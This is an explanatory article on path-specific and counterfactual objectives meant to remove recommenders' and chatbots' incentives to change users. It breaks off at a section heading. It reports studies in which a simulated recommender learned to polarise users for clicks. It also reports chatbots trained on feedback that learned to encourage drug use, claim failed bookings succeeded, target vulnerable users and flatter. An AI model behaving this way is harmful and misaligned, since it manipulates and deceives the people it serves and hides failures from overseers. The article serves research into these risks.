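# Path-specific and counterfactual objectives that remove incentives to influence users

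## Background: learning from users' responses, and diagrams of cause and effect

Path-specific and counterfactual objectives are ways of scoring the actions of a machine-learning system that learns from people's responses. An ordinary objective credits an action with all its effects, including those that come from changing the person. A video feed that earns a point for each click can therefore earn more by first narrowing a viewer's taste to a kind of video that the viewer will click almost every time. A path-specific objective excludes reward gained this way by scoring each action as if it had not affected the viewer's preferences. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) proposed the general form in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, with recommender systems (the programs that choose what a person sees next on a platform) as their leading example.

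The proposal combines reinforcement learning, which explains how a system that learns from users' responses comes to act as it does, with causal modelling, which provides a notation for describing what would have happened if something had been different.

### Learning from clicks and ratings

Most large recommenders use a model trained on logs of what users saw and how they responded. The model predicts the response to each candidate item, and the recommender shows the items with the best predicted responses. In the For You feed on X, for example, a neural network estimates the probability of each kind of engagement with a post, and the post's final score is a weighted combination of those estimates. Developers can train a chat assistant on similar signals, such as users' ratings or thumbs-ups on its replies.

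Reinforcement learning adds a concern for what comes later. Its usual mathematical frame is the Markov decision process, a model of choices made one after another. Ben Ayed, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *RecoMind*, describe a recommender of this kind that they built at Pinterest, and their version shows what each part of the frame stands for in practice. The *state* is what the system has on record when it chooses: a numerical summary of the user's interests, plus the most recent items it showed and the user's responses to them. An *action* is an item to show, out of hundreds of millions. The *reward* is a number computed from responses such as saving or hiding the item, each with its own weight. *Transition probabilities* describe how the state changes after an action; the word "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, and not on the longer history.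 A *policy* is a rule that picks an action in every state. Training searches for the policy with the highest expected total

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where r₀ is the reward at the first step, r₁ the reward at the second, and so on. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count.

The value of γ determines how much later rewards count. *A Production-Ready RL Framework for Personalized Utility Tuning with Pareto Sweeping* (2026), also from Pinterest, sets it to 0 on the grounds that each choice affects only the current request, so the score leaves out any later effect on the user. Ben Ayed and colleagues instead add up reward over a whole session. In a live test on a video streaming platform, their policy increased the number of videos that people watched for more than ten seconds by 15.81 per cent over the conventional approach. This gives companies a reason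 to build systems that look ahead, but it does not show that anyone's tastes changed. A better order of items can also lengthen a session for someone whose tastes stay the same.

In all of these systems, the reward is a response that the platform can record. *MTRec* (2025) infers what users like from what they do, and separately models a "mental reward", the user's own satisfaction with an item, which is hidden from the recommender.

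### Russell's worry

In *Human Compatible* (2019), Stuart Russell argued that a feed designed to maximise clicks can do better by changing people's preferences than by showing them what they already like: "The solution is to change the user's preferences so that they become more predictable." A feed can supply a predictable person with items they are likely to click, and Russell adds that people with more extreme political views tend to be more predictable. No engineer has to intend this, because training by trial and error favours whichever actions raise the reward, including any that raise it by changing the user.

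Russell claims here that a capable enough optimiser would gain from making users more predictable, and that social media feeds were already doing this in 2019 (he counts the resurgence of fascism among the consequences). A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing …*, accepts the first claim but doubts the second. It argues that making a person more predictable is hard, so for present algorithms any gain from it would probably be hidden by noise and by the much larger gain from showing people what they are already likely to click. The post also points out that a feed can raise later clicks by telling someone about a YouTube channel they didn't know, which informs them without changing what they want. The doubt is fair, because Russell describes a mechanism but offers no measurement of it.

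The mechanism also needs a system that counts later clicks. If γ is 0, the score leaves out any clicks users make after the system has changed them. Russell's later chapter *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* is more careful on this point, linking the manipulation to the algorithms' pursuit of a long-term objective.

Rewarding a system for leaving users with good preferences would require someone to specify which preferences are good. Farquhar and colleagues doubt that this is feasible. There may be no defensible ranking of, say, political views, and even if there is one, we may not trust the designers of a feed to describe it. Such a reward would also give the system an incentive to push people towards the approved preferences.

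Leaving preferences out of the reward is no better. A reward that counts clicks already leaves them out, but the system still gains from changing them because preferences affect clicks. Rewarding satisfaction instead of clicks would not be enough either, since a person whose taste has narrowed may be sincerely pleased with a narrower selection. Russell's own approach, building machines that start out uncertain about what people want and learn it from their behaviour, has the same problem. He acknowledges this, listing among the chapter's open problems how to ensure that AI systems have no incentive to change human preferences "in order to make them easier to satisfy".

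### A two-step example

A small case with invented numbers makes the worry exact. A feed shows a user two items, one after the other, and earns one point for each click. It has a balanced item and a hook. The user starts with varied taste. One showing of the hook makes the taste narrow, while the balanced item leaves it as it was. The probability of a click depends on the item and on the taste:

| | User with varied taste | User with narrow taste |
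|---|---|---|
| Balanced item | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Hook | 0.4 | 0.9 |

At the second step, the feed shows whichever item suits the user's taste by then, so a varied user gets the balanced item and a narrow user gets the hook. The only choice left is the first item. Clicks at both steps count in full (γ = 1).

- Balanced first: 0.6 at the first step, then 0.6 from a user whose taste is still varied. Expected clicks: 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2.
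- Hook first: 0.4 at the first step, then 0.9 from a user whose taste is now narrow. Expected clicks: 0.4 + 0.9 = 1.3.

A system that maximises clicks therefore shows the hook to a user who currently prefers the balanced item. It gives up 0.2 of a click now to gain 0.3 later. Afterwards, the user is also more predictable in Russell's sense, because the best available item draws a click nine times in ten instead of six.

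The margin is thin and depends on the numbers. If a narrow user clicked the hook with probability 0.7, showing the hook first would yield only 1.1 expected clicks, and the feed would do better to leave the user alone. This illustrates the Forum post's doubt. Whether a real platform gains by changing people depends on how large the later gain is compared with the immediate loss, and no general argument settles that. The example also doesn't measure how well the user's life goes, and narrow taste may or may not be bad for this person. The objection is that the feed settled the matter by counting its own clicks.

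### Drawing what affects what

*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) analyses such cases with causal influence diagrams. These diagrams consist of nodes joined by arrows. An arrow from one node to another means that the first directly affects the second, and no chain of arrows leads back to its starting point. There are three types of node. A *decision node* is a choice the agent makes. A *reward node* ("utility node" in the paper) is something the agent tries to maximise, and no arrows leave it. Every other node is a *chance node* ("structure node" in the paper). An arrow into a decision node instead marks information the agent has when it chooses.

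The two-step example needs five nodes. The first item is the decision. The first click and the second click are the rewards. The user's taste after the first item is a chance node. So is the second item, because a fixed rule selects it and the agent has no further choice to make. (Filling in a rule for later choices, so that a single decision remains, is a standard way of simplifying these diagrams.) The starting taste is the same in every case and needs no node. Five arrows connect the rest:

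- from the first item to the first click;
- from the first item to the taste;
- from the taste to the second item;
- from the taste to the second click;
- from the second item to the second click.

Every path in the diagram from the first item to the second click goes through the user's taste, so the hook's entire advantage at the second step comes from having changed the user. Everitt and colleagues give a test that uses only a diagram's arrows to determine whether an agent could gain by influencing a particular variable.

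Arrows show that one thing affects another but not how much. The numbers come from a *structural causal model*, which has variables that it explains and background variables that it does not. Each explained variable has a function that determines its exact value from its own background variable and the variables with arrows into it. The background variables are random and independent of one another, and all the chance in the model comes from them. In the example, the taste is narrow if the first item is the hook and varied otherwise. For the second click, the background variable can be a random number between 0 and 1, and the user clicks if this number is below the probability in the table. The decision node has no function until the agent has a policy, which supplies one.

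An *intervention*, written do(X = x), replaces the function for X with the constant x. Everything downstream of X then follows as usual, but the things that normally determine X no longer affect it. This differs from observing that X has the value x. Suppose that half of a large group of users saw the balanced item first and half saw the hook. Among users whose second item was the hook, 90 per cent click it, because only narrow users get it. If everyone is instead shown the hook at the second step, written do(second item = hook), the narrow half still click with probability 0.9, but the varied half click with probability 0.4, so the average falls to 0.65. The 90 per cent in the logs therefore greatly overstates the click rate that would result from showing everyone the hook.

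### What would have happened otherwise

A *counterfactual* is what a variable would have been if the action had been different, given what actually happened. Working it out therefore takes more than an intervention. *Causality: a brief introduction*, by Hammond, Everitt and colleagues, gives the example of a garden sprinkler that runs whenever it is not raining, and grass that turns green if it rains or the sprinkler runs. Suppose the sprinkler is on and the grass is green, and we want to know whether the grass would have been green with the sprinkler off. We first use the observations to update our beliefs about the background. Since the sprinkler is on, it is not raining. We then intervene to switch the sprinkler off. Finally, we work out the consequence under the same background. With no rain and no sprinkler, the grass would not have been green.

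The same steps work for the feed. Suppose it showed the hook first, and the user clicked the second item. We want the probability that this user would also have clicked the second item if the feed had started with the balanced one. Since the user clicked, their random number must have been below 0.9. With the balanced item first, the user's taste would have stayed varied, the second item would have been the balanced one, and the user would have clicked if the number was below 0.6. The probability is therefore 0.6/0.9, or 2/3.

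That answer assumes that one random number determines the user's response to either item. If each item had its own independent random number, the click on the hook would carry no information about the balanced item, and the answer would be 0.6. No experiment on this feed could distinguish the two models, because each user can be shown only one of the two sequences, and both models then predict the same click rates.

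The user's taste is easier to determine, because in the example it doesn't depend on chance. If the first item had been the balanced one, this user's taste would have been varied. Everitt and colleagues write such counterfactual quantities with a subscript, so O_d stands for the opinion a user would have after seeing post d. They then put one counterfactual inside another. Their illustration is the number of clicks a feed's usual posts would get from a user who held the opinions that apolitical posts would have produced. No actual user experiences this combination, because the opinions come from different posts than the ones the feed shows. A path-specific objective scores the first item in the same way, by combining the item the feed actually shows with the taste the user would have had without it.

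## User tampering: when a learning system gains by changing its users

An agent has an *instrumental control incentive* over a variable if it can affect its reward through that variable. In the two-step example, the feed could do this through the user's taste. *User tampering* is the case where the variable is a person's preferences or opinions and a recommender changes them as a means to later engagement.

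### The incentive as a formula and as a path

Everitt and colleagues define the incentive by putting one counterfactual inside another. Let D be the decision, X the variable, U the total reward and pa the information the agent has when it decides. Let U(X_d) be the total reward if X took the value that decision d would have given it, while D kept all its other effects. The agent has an instrumental control incentive over X if, for some d and under every optimal policy,

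E[U(X_d) | pa] ≠ E[U | pa]

The right side is the reward an optimal agent expects under ordinary conditions. The left side is the reward it would expect if X alone responded to d. If the two differ, the agent's effect on X changes its expected reward.

In the two-step example, X is the user's taste, and the best first item is the hook, which gives 1.3 expected clicks in total. The left side keeps the hook as the first item but gives the user the taste that the balanced item would have left. The user still clicks the hook with probability 0.4. The taste stays varied, so the fixed rule picks the balanced item second, and the user clicks it with probability 0.6. The expected total is 1.0 instead of 1.3, so the feed has an instrumental control incentive over the taste.

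The formula requires only that the two sides differ. It leaves open which is larger, and what it would cost the agent to bring the change about. To see how much this matters, vary one number in the example, the probability that a narrow user clicks the hook:

| Narrow user's probability of clicking the hook | Best first item | Expected clicks | Expected clicks if the taste were as the other item would leave it | Incentive over the taste? |
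|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | Hook | 1.3 | 1.0 | Yes |
| 0.7 | Balanced | 1.2 | 1.3 | Yes |
| 0.6 | Balanced | 1.2 | 1.2 | No |
| 0.5 | Balanced | 1.2 | 1.1 | Yes |

At 0.7, the feed would gain 0.1 of a click if the user's taste narrowed on its own. But the feed can narrow it only by showing the hook, which loses 0.2 of a click at the first step, so the best policy leaves the user alone even though the incentive exists. A system can therefore have an instrumental control incentive without having a reason to manipulate the user. At 0.6, the user's taste makes no difference to the score, so there is no incentive. At 0.5, a narrow taste yields a lower score than a varied one, so the incentive is to keep the taste as it is.

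Working all this out takes every probability in the model, but Everitt and colleagues also prove a test that needs only the arrows. A diagram *admits* an instrumental control incentive over X if and only if it has a directed path from the decision to a reward node that passes through X. "Admits" means that at least one set of functions and probabilities consistent with the arrows produces the incentive. Without such a path, either the decision cannot affect X or X cannot affect any reward, so the two sides of the formula are equal whatever the probabilities. Conversely, for any diagram that has such a path, they show how to construct a model in which the two sides differ.

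A missing path therefore rules the incentive out, but a path can be present without an incentive, as in one of the table's four rows, which all share the same five arrows. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that a graph cannot show how strong an incentive is, and that the method depends on knowing the causal relationships. An engineer who forgot the arrow from the first item to the taste would wrongly conclude that the feed had no incentive to change the user's taste.

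Everitt and colleagues give the example of a recommender that chooses posts using a model of the user's original opinions. The recommender would benefit from controlling those opinions, but it can't influence them because the posts come later. The user's opinions after seeing the posts, however, do lie on a path from the posts to clicks. Everitt and colleagues suggest that emotional users may be easier to predict, so posts that stir strong emotions could raise the click rate.

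The definition leaves out changes in a person that bring the agent no reward. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, use a broader definition that includes them. They compare how a person's preferences would develop if the system did nothing with how they would develop under an optimal policy. If every optimal policy changes that development, they count an incentive for influence. Suppose a feed counted only the first click, and the item most likely to get that click also narrowed the user's taste. Carroll and colleagues would find an incentive for influence, but Everitt and colleagues would find no instrumental control incentive, because the change in taste brings the feed no reward. Everitt and colleagues' definition fits user tampering better, because tampering means changing users as a means to something else.

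### Alice, Bob and the preferences no one records

In a diagram drawn directly from the recommendation problem's Markov decision process, the record of the user's recent clicks informs a recommendation, the record and the recommendation together determine the next record, and the reward comes from comparing the two records. The diagram does not include the user's preferences.

Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, use a thought experiment to show what a recommender platform's records can miss. Two students, Alice and Bob, have just joined a platform. It has recommended the same three articles about student politics to both, and both have clicked all three. Alice is interested in politics, but Bob clicked because his friends were in the cover photos. The platform's records of them are identical, yet Alice is more likely to click if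 the next article is about federal politics.

Kasirzadeh and Evans therefore add a hidden variable for the preferences that a user's recorded behaviour does not capture. One kind of arrow runs from the user's present preferences to the next click record, because Alice's interests affect what she clicks. Another runs from each recommendation to the user's later preferences, because what people read can change their interests. Kasirzadeh and Evans do not specify how strong these effects are, and they allow the preferences at one moment to depend on the user's whole past.

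The enlarged diagram has two kinds of path from a recommendation to a reward. Some pass only through click records, and these are harmless because the designer wants the system to reach states in which people have liked its recommendations. Others go from a recommendation to the user's later preferences, then to a later click record, and then to a reward. By the graphical test, this second kind of path means that the diagram admits an instrumental control incentive over the user's preferences.

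Kasirzadeh and Evans argue that no practical redesign of the state rules out user tampering. A system with no record of past successes could not learn which recommendations work, and any such record reflects the user's preferences. Measuring more does not help either. In an appendix, they extend the reward to cover how long a person stays on an article after clicking. This adds a second hidden variable to the diagram, for how the person responds to what they open, and recommendations can influence that variable too.

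### Learnable and exploited

A path makes tampering possible in principle. To describe what a particular system does, Kasirzadeh and Evans use the idea of an *instrumental goal*, which is an instrumental control incentive with a direction. An agent has an instrumental goal to influence a variable in a certain way if it can do so and doing so raises its expected reward. They then give two definitions.

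User tampering is *learnable* for a recommender if and only if the recommender has an instrumental goal to affect the user's hidden preferences at some point.

A recommender *exploits* user tampering if and only if, in at least one state, its learned policy makes a different recommendation from the policy that the same learning process would have produced if recommendations had no effect on the user's later preferences.

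Both definitions apply to the original two-step example. Narrowing the user's taste raises the expected total from 1.2 to 1.3, so tampering is learnable. If the hook could not change anyone, showing it first would yield only 1.0, with 0.4 from the first step and 0.6 from a user whose taste was still varied, and the feed would learn to show the balanced item. Because the hook does change users, the feed learns to show it instead, and so exploits user tampering. If a narrow user clicked the hook with probability 0.7, the feed would show the balanced item whether or not the hook could change users, so it would not exploit user tampering.

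The comparison policy makes the second definition precise but hard to apply, because it has to be trained in a world where recommendations don't change people. That is possible in a simulation but not on a live platform. The definition also covers more than the word "tampering" suggests, since one recommendation that differs from the comparison policy's is enough, whatever the reason. For example, a recommender would count if it held back a dull lecture because it might put someone off a subject they enjoy, but would have shown the lecture to a person whose interests could not change. Kasirzadeh and Evans use "preferences", "opinions", "beliefs" and "interests" interchangeably, so a recommender that plans around informing people counts just as much as one that plans around inflaming them.

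### Changing the user without touching the reward

*Reward tampering* is an agent's interference with the process that computes its reward. In the standard model, the reward function has adjustable parameters with one intended setting. The agent is rewarded according to its estimate of that setting, and its actions can shift the estimate. The agent then gains by shifting the estimate to one under which whatever it does scores well.

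Kasirzadeh and Evans classify user tampering as "transition tampering", not reward tampering. In a recommender, the reward function is an explicit rule that converts clicks and likes into numbers, and the recommender does not change it. The user is part of the environment, even though someone who decides whether to click can look like a judge handing out the reward. Users' preferences help determine which state follows a recommendation, so a recommender that changes those preferences changes the transition probabilities. In the two-step example, a click is always worth one point, and the hook changes how often the user clicks.

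Auditors would therefore find nothing wrong with the reward code, because the counter works as its designers intended. For this reason, Kasirzadeh and Evans doubt that remedies devised for reward tampering will work against user tampering.

Carroll and colleagues instead put the user's preferences inside the reward. Their *dynamic-reward decision process* (DR-MDP) models sequential choice in which the system can change the person's own standard of evaluation. In one of their examples, a system can expose a man to conspiracy theories. He rates the first exposure at −100, but it turns him into a believer, and a believer rates every further exposure at +100. The loss and gain cancel out after two steps, and from the third step on, a system that adds up his ratings as he gives them does best by making him a believer. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommenders trained by reinforcement learning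 in effect maximise such a sum, because each click comes from the user as they are at that moment.

The two framings can describe the same feed, and the choice between them is partly about how to record the same change. If the model records only a change in how often the man clicks, it doesn't represent anyone objecting to that change. But if it gives him two standards of evaluation, the designer has to choose which one to judge the system by. The example is disturbing because the man, judging by his second standard, approves of how he came to hold it.

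### A simulated recommender that learns to polarise

To find out whether a learning algorithm would exploit such a path, Kasirzadeh and Evans built a small simulation. (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike had studied simulated recommenders that shift their users before, with a different training method.) The recommender offers a user 30 political articles in a row, each from a left-wing, a centrist or a right-wing source, and earns one point per click. Every user has three hidden numbers, their probabilities of clicking an article from each source:

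| User | Left-wing source | Centrist source | Right-wing source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong left | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Moderate left | 0.3 | 0.25 | 0.1 |
| Centrist | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Moderate right | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.3 |
| Strong right | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.4 |

These numbers change under one rule. When a left-wing user sees a right-wing article, their probability of clicking left-wing articles is multiplied by a random factor that averages more than 1, with the probability capped at 0.75. Right-wing users react to left-wing articles in the same way, and centrists do not change. Kasirzadeh and Evans took the idea from social media research, which found that heavy exposure to opposing views can make people more partisan.

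The recommender has no access to these probabilities. Its state consists of six counts: how many articles from each source it has shown, and how many of those the user has clicked. It uses Q-learning, which estimates the total future reward for each action in each state and updates the estimates as results come in. Kasirzadeh and Evans chose the tabular form, which has a separate entry for every combination of state and action, over the neural networks that industry uses, because tabular Q-learning provably converges on the best policy. A neural network might have converged on a good, safe policy even if a better one that relied on tampering existed, and the experiment would then have missed the tampering policy. The discount factor is 0.999, so the last click counts for almost as much as the first.

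To estimate roughly what the recommender could gain, suppose the random factor were always 1.1. Seven right-wing articles would then raise a strong left user's probability of clicking left-wing articles from 0.4 to the cap of 0.75. The user would click with probability 0.1 during those seven steps and 0.75 during the remaining 23, for a total of about 18 expected clicks. A recommender that showed only left-wing articles, without changing the user's opinions, would get 12.

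After training, Kasirzadeh and Evans ran the learned policy through 10,000 episodes with each of the five users. With left-wing users, it mostly showed left-wing and centrist articles for about the first quarter of an episode, and the user's clicks revealed the user's type. In the second quarter it mostly showed right-wing articles, which these users rarely click. In the second half it switched to left-wing articles and collected clicks from users who were now further to the left. With right-wing users it followed the same pattern with left and right swapped. It mostly showed centrist articles to centrists.

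The same phases appeared with simulated users who were not part of the recommender's training, including some with more extreme views and some who almost never clicked centrist articles. Repeated training runs produced much the same policy.

Kasirzadeh and Evans did not train the comparison policy that their second definition requires. The centrists are a partial substitute, because they are the only group whom recommendations cannot change. The recommender simply showed them what they already liked. It temporarily recommended unpopular articles only where doing so would change the user, and it is hard to see another reason for it to do this.

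Kasirzadeh and Evans built the polarising effect into their simulation, so the experiment shows that a learning algorithm will find and use such an effect without any hint that it exists. It can't show whether real readers respond that way, or strongly enough to make up for the clicks lost in the meantime. The simulated users' opinions also never change for reasons unrelated to the recommendations, and the simulation has only 30 articles from three sources, far fewer than a platform with millions of items. Kasirzadeh and Evans describe their environment as highly abstracted and suggest extending it in most of these ways.

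They also compared the learned policy with a crude baseline, which recommends at random for the first ten articles and then uses only the source that has done best. The baseline earned similar total reward. Kasirzadeh and Evans find this worrying, because the algorithm kept converging on the unsafe policy when a safer one would have done nearly as well. It could also be encouraging, if platforms can give up tampering and lose little reward. But the baseline also polarises users. On average, more than three of its ten random articles come from the side opposed to a partisan user, and each has the same polarising effect. Some of its later clicks therefore come from users it polarised by accident, so we cannot tell from the comparison how much reward a recommender would lose by leaving opinions as they are.

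### Chatbots trained on simulated approval

By 2024 the same worry applied to chatbots trained on users' thumbs-ups. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested it on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that had already had safety training. Language models also simulated the users. Llama-3-8B-Instruct did this in three of the four settings, and GPT-4o-mini did it in the fourth, action-advice. After each conversation, the simulated user rated the chatbot's replies from 1 to 10. Williams and colleagues treated the best-rated sixteenth of the conversations as thumbs-ups and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-downs, trained the chatbot on both, and repeated the cycle with the updated chatbot. The training method, Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, needs only replies labelled good or bad, which is how companies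 get feedback from their users.

The conversations began from about 128,000 different prompts in four settings:

- In *therapy-talk*, a user wants to do something harmful, such as going back to a drug, and likes to hear encouragement.
- In *booking-assistance*, the chatbot tries to book a ticket for the user, but the booking tool returns an error that the user cannot see.
- In *action-advice*, a user is unsure about trying something harmful, such as smoking, and those who go ahead have a good experience and give higher ratings afterwards.
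- In *political-questions*, the user's question reveals their political views.

Harmful behaviour emerged in all four within a few rounds of training. The chatbot encouraged drug use and theft, and agreed with extreme political views. It didn't tell undecided users the drawbacks of what they were considering. When a booking failed, it claimed success, ignored the failure, or questioned whether the trip was a good idea. The same pattern appeared with Gemma-2 models of up to 27 billion parameters.

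In those runs, harmful replies could get positive feedback from every simulated user. Since most real people would not thank a therapist for encouraging an addiction, Williams and colleagues repeated therapy-talk with a mixed population. Even when only 2 per cent of users were "gameable" in this way, the chatbot learned to recognise them and to behave harmfully only with them. At first, it had access to profiles that described them as gullible or dependent. In a later experiment, the groups differed only in their favourite colour, and the chatbot learned to target people who liked red. In another, both groups opened the conversation identically, so the chatbot had to distinguish them by what they said later. It behaved harmfully in 75 per cent of conversations with gameable users and 20 per cent of conversations with the others.

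The obvious safeguards worked poorly. Williams and colleagues mixed standard safety data into the training, making up as much as three quarters of it, but the harmful behaviour in therapy-talk barely declined. They also had another model, GPT-4o-mini, remove harmful conversations before each round of training. This often helped, but in booking-assistance the chatbot stopped lying about bookings and instead steered people away from making them, a subtler form of deception. Scores on public benchmarks for sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) and toxicity often changed little after training. They did not change at all when 2 per cent of users were gameable, since general test prompts seldom contain the cues that trigger the behaviour.

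This is weak evidence about real people. The ratings came from language models told how to react, the booking tool always failed, and Williams and colleagues concede that rewarding users for taking harmful advice is unrealistic. They reply that a small minority of suitable users would be enough. The 2 per cent result supports this, provided that such a minority exists and rates replies as the simulation assumes.

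The experiment also differs in kind from the polarising recommender. Williams and colleagues call what they found *feedback gaming*, and reserve "tampering" for deeper and more lasting changes to people, such as changes in their preferences or values. In therapy-talk, the conversation is a single exchange, and the chatbot earns its high rating by endorsing what the user already wants. It can do this without changing the user's preferences, so an objective that scored the reply as if those preferences had stayed the same would still reward the flattery. In booking-assistance, the high rating depends on the user holding a false belief. Only action-advice resembles the two-step feed, because there the chatbot first changes what the user does and then benefits from the user's later mood. Williams and colleagues also tried conversations of up to ten steps, where slower forms of influence might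 be rewarded, but training became unstable and harmful behaviour did not increase significantly.

### What training on real users has added

Experiments with real users followed in 2025, when Han, Chen and colleagues (*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*) trained versions of Meta's AI assistant on the heart emoji that people can attach to a reply. About one message in a thousand receives this "Love" reaction. They trained a model on a million examples to predict these reactions, then used its predictions as a reward alongside separate rewards for helpfulness and safety. They weighted the predicted reactions at 0, 0.1 or 0.3, against 0.7 for helpfulness and 0.3 for safety, and tested the three versions on live traffic, with at least a million prompts each.

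The lower weight raised the rate of Love reactions by 9.7 per cent and the higher weight by 28 per cent. The most visible change was a more positive, bubbly tone. Helpfulness scores fell more at the higher weight, and safety scores fell in both versions. The prediction model also tended to give justified refusals lower scores, because people seldom send a Love reaction when a chatbot refuses their request. When Han and colleagues optimized too strongly for the reward, the chatbot began adding lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!" to the end of its replies.

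This chatbot gamed its reward with real users, though the effect was harmless compared with that of the simulated therapist. But a higher rate of hearts does not show that anyone's preferences changed, since the same people may react more often to a warmer tone. The chatbot also had little incentive to change preferences, because training rewarded it only for the predicted reaction to the current reply. An effect that appeared only in later conversations would have earned no reward. Han and colleagues chose the heart partly because users who gave more of them on their first day were more likely to be active in their second week. That is a correlation, but it explains why a company would treat an immediate reaction as a stand-in for long-term use.

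Two later papers handle such gaming differently. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), an account of improving chat models in production, reports that models predicting whether a user would continue the conversation or give a thumbs-up agreed well with the team's main measure of quality, yet were unsuitable as rewards for online reinforcement learning. Users tend to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, amid thanks and good wishes, so the models learned to score flattery highly. Users also seldom reward a clarifying question, waiting instead for the final answer, so the models scored long answers above questions about what the person meant. The team now uses the predictions only as an additional score when ranking candidate replies. *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026) keeps user signals as a training target. Its reward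 model predicts several distinct behaviours over several periods of time, whereas Han and colleagues predicted a single reaction. Developers can then see which behaviour a chatbot is increasing, and reward or penalise each one separately.

Researchers also disagree about how much of chatbots' agreeableness comes from people's approval. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) explains mathematically how training on human preferences can produce it. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) first fits a reward model to people's choices between replies, then trains the chatbot to score well on it. The paper proves that sycophancy increases if, among the replies the chatbot might give before this training, sycophantic ones are overrepresented among those with high rewards. In experiments, this bias in the reward predicted whether training would make a model more or less sycophantic.

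*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) tested three large datasets of people's choices for a tilt toward agreeable replies. It measured how much more often people chose the more agreeable of two replies than the less agreeable one. The margin was 10.6 percentage points in one dataset, 8.6 in another and 1.5 in the third, and it was often largest where the user was right and agreement was appropriate. For invalid moral or interpersonal claims, the margin was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on competing replies, but −2.3 in Community Alignment, a dataset built to capture diverse values across five countries. The incentive to flatter therefore depends a great deal on whose preferences developers collect and how they collect them.

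Bhattacharjee and colleagues found a larger effect outside training, where placing a profile of the user directly before a question raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by 6.97 percentage points across 14 models. The profile does not change the rewards the model received in training, although training may well have made the model ready to go along with it. A rise in flattery in a deployed chatbot is therefore not by itself a sign that the system is currently learning to exploit its users.

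## Path-specific objectives: scoring an action as if the user had not been changed

Farquhar and colleagues remove the incentive for user tampering by leaving the reward as it is but not counting the part that comes through changes in the user's preferences. The designer first decides which parts of the world the system may not use as a means of getting reward. Each action then earns the reward it would have brought if those parts had developed as they would under a default action.

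### Delicate and robust state

Farquhar and colleagues call a part of the state *delicate* if it is both subtle and manipulable. It is *subtle* if it is hard to write a reward for, and *manipulable* if deliberate influence on it can easily do harm. They give five reasons why a state might be subtle:

- There may be no defensible ranking of its possible values, as with political views.
- We may not trust the designers to describe the ranking. Few parents would let a video platform's engineers draw up a list of the best hobbies for a child.
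- The designers may be unable to enforce the reward. If the delicate state is the machinery that calculates the reward, an agent that alters the machinery may also disable the penalty for altering it.
- The law may forbid the reward. Paying a trading program to push up the price of a share could amount to market manipulation.
- The designers may want to keep roles separate. If a second agent relies on the first agent's performance score, the first agent should not be working on the score itself. Judges are in a similar position when they have to apply the law as it stands and ignore the political consequences.

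Users' preferences are subtle for the first two reasons. The third reason covers reward tampering, so user tampering and reward tampering are the same problem in this scheme, with a different delicate state, whereas they are different problems in Kasirzadeh and Evans's.

The rest of the state is *robust*, and the agent may use it to obtain reward. The state at each step t consists of a robust part, S_t, and a delicate part, Z_t. The next state and the reward can depend on both.

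Deciding which parts of the state are delicate and which are robust is a moral decision, as Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge. In their simulated recommender, they treat preferences as delicate and loyalty, meaning how readily a type of user comes back, as robust. They think it is wrong to try to change what people want but fine to win their loyalty with good service. Someone worried about compulsive use might well treat loyalty as delicate too. In the two-step example, the user's taste is delicate and the second item is robust.

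Removing the incentive to influence a delicate state makes a system safe only if the state is also *stable*, meaning that unintended influence is unlikely to harm it.

### Pearl's path-specific effects

To leave out one route to reward, we need to measure an effect along some causal paths and not others. *Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2001) provides a way to do this, using the example of a drug that causes headaches. Patients take aspirin for the headaches, and the aspirin may change how well the drug works. The drug's *total effect* is the difference in recovery with and without it when patients take aspirin as they normally would. To measure the drug's effect apart from the aspirin, we have to hold aspirin use fixed at some level, and there are two ways to choose that level.

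A *controlled* direct effect fixes the aspirin dose at a level that the investigator picks for everyone, while a *natural* direct effect fixes it, for each patient, at the dose that patient would have taken without the drug. For example, suppose a patient uses aspirin only when on the drug, and the drug works for this patient only in combination with aspirin. The natural direct effect is zero, because the patient would have taken no aspirin without the drug, and the drug alone does nothing. But the controlled direct effect at a normal dose of aspirin is not zero.

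The natural effect shows whether the drug would still work if the manufacturer got rid of the headaches it causes. Pearl points out that this is different from setting everyone's headaches to zero, since people also get headaches for other reasons. The manufacturer would switch off only the causal path from the drug to headaches. A path-specific objective treats users' preferences the same way. They can still differ between people and change over time, but the calculation switches off the path from the system's own action to them.

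Pearl extended the idea to any set of paths. In his example, X affects Z and W, Z affects W and Y, and W affects Y. Suppose we want only the effect that travels along X → Z → W → Y. We cannot hold Z or W constant, because both have to change for the effect to get through. Instead:

1. Choose a reference value for X, and work out what every variable would be under it.
2. Mark the arrows that belong to the chosen path.
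3. In each variable's function, use the new value of any input that arrives along a marked arrow, and the reference value of any other input.
4. Calculate Y, and subtract the value it has under the reference.

Suppose that Z = X, W = Z + X and Y = Z + 2W, and that X changes from a reference value of 0, where all the variables are 0, to 1. If the change spreads along every arrow, then Z = 1, W = 2 and Y = 5, so the total effect is 5. If it spreads only along the chosen path, X → Z → W → Y, then Z is again 1. The function for W uses the new Z but the old X, so W = 1 + 0 = 1. The function for Y uses the new W but the old Z, so Y = 0 + 2 × 1 = 2. The chosen path therefore carries 2 of the total effect of 5. This calculation gives Z two values at once, 1 where it feeds into W and 0 where it feeds into Y, whereas an ordinary intervention sets Z to a single value.

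### From an effect to an objective

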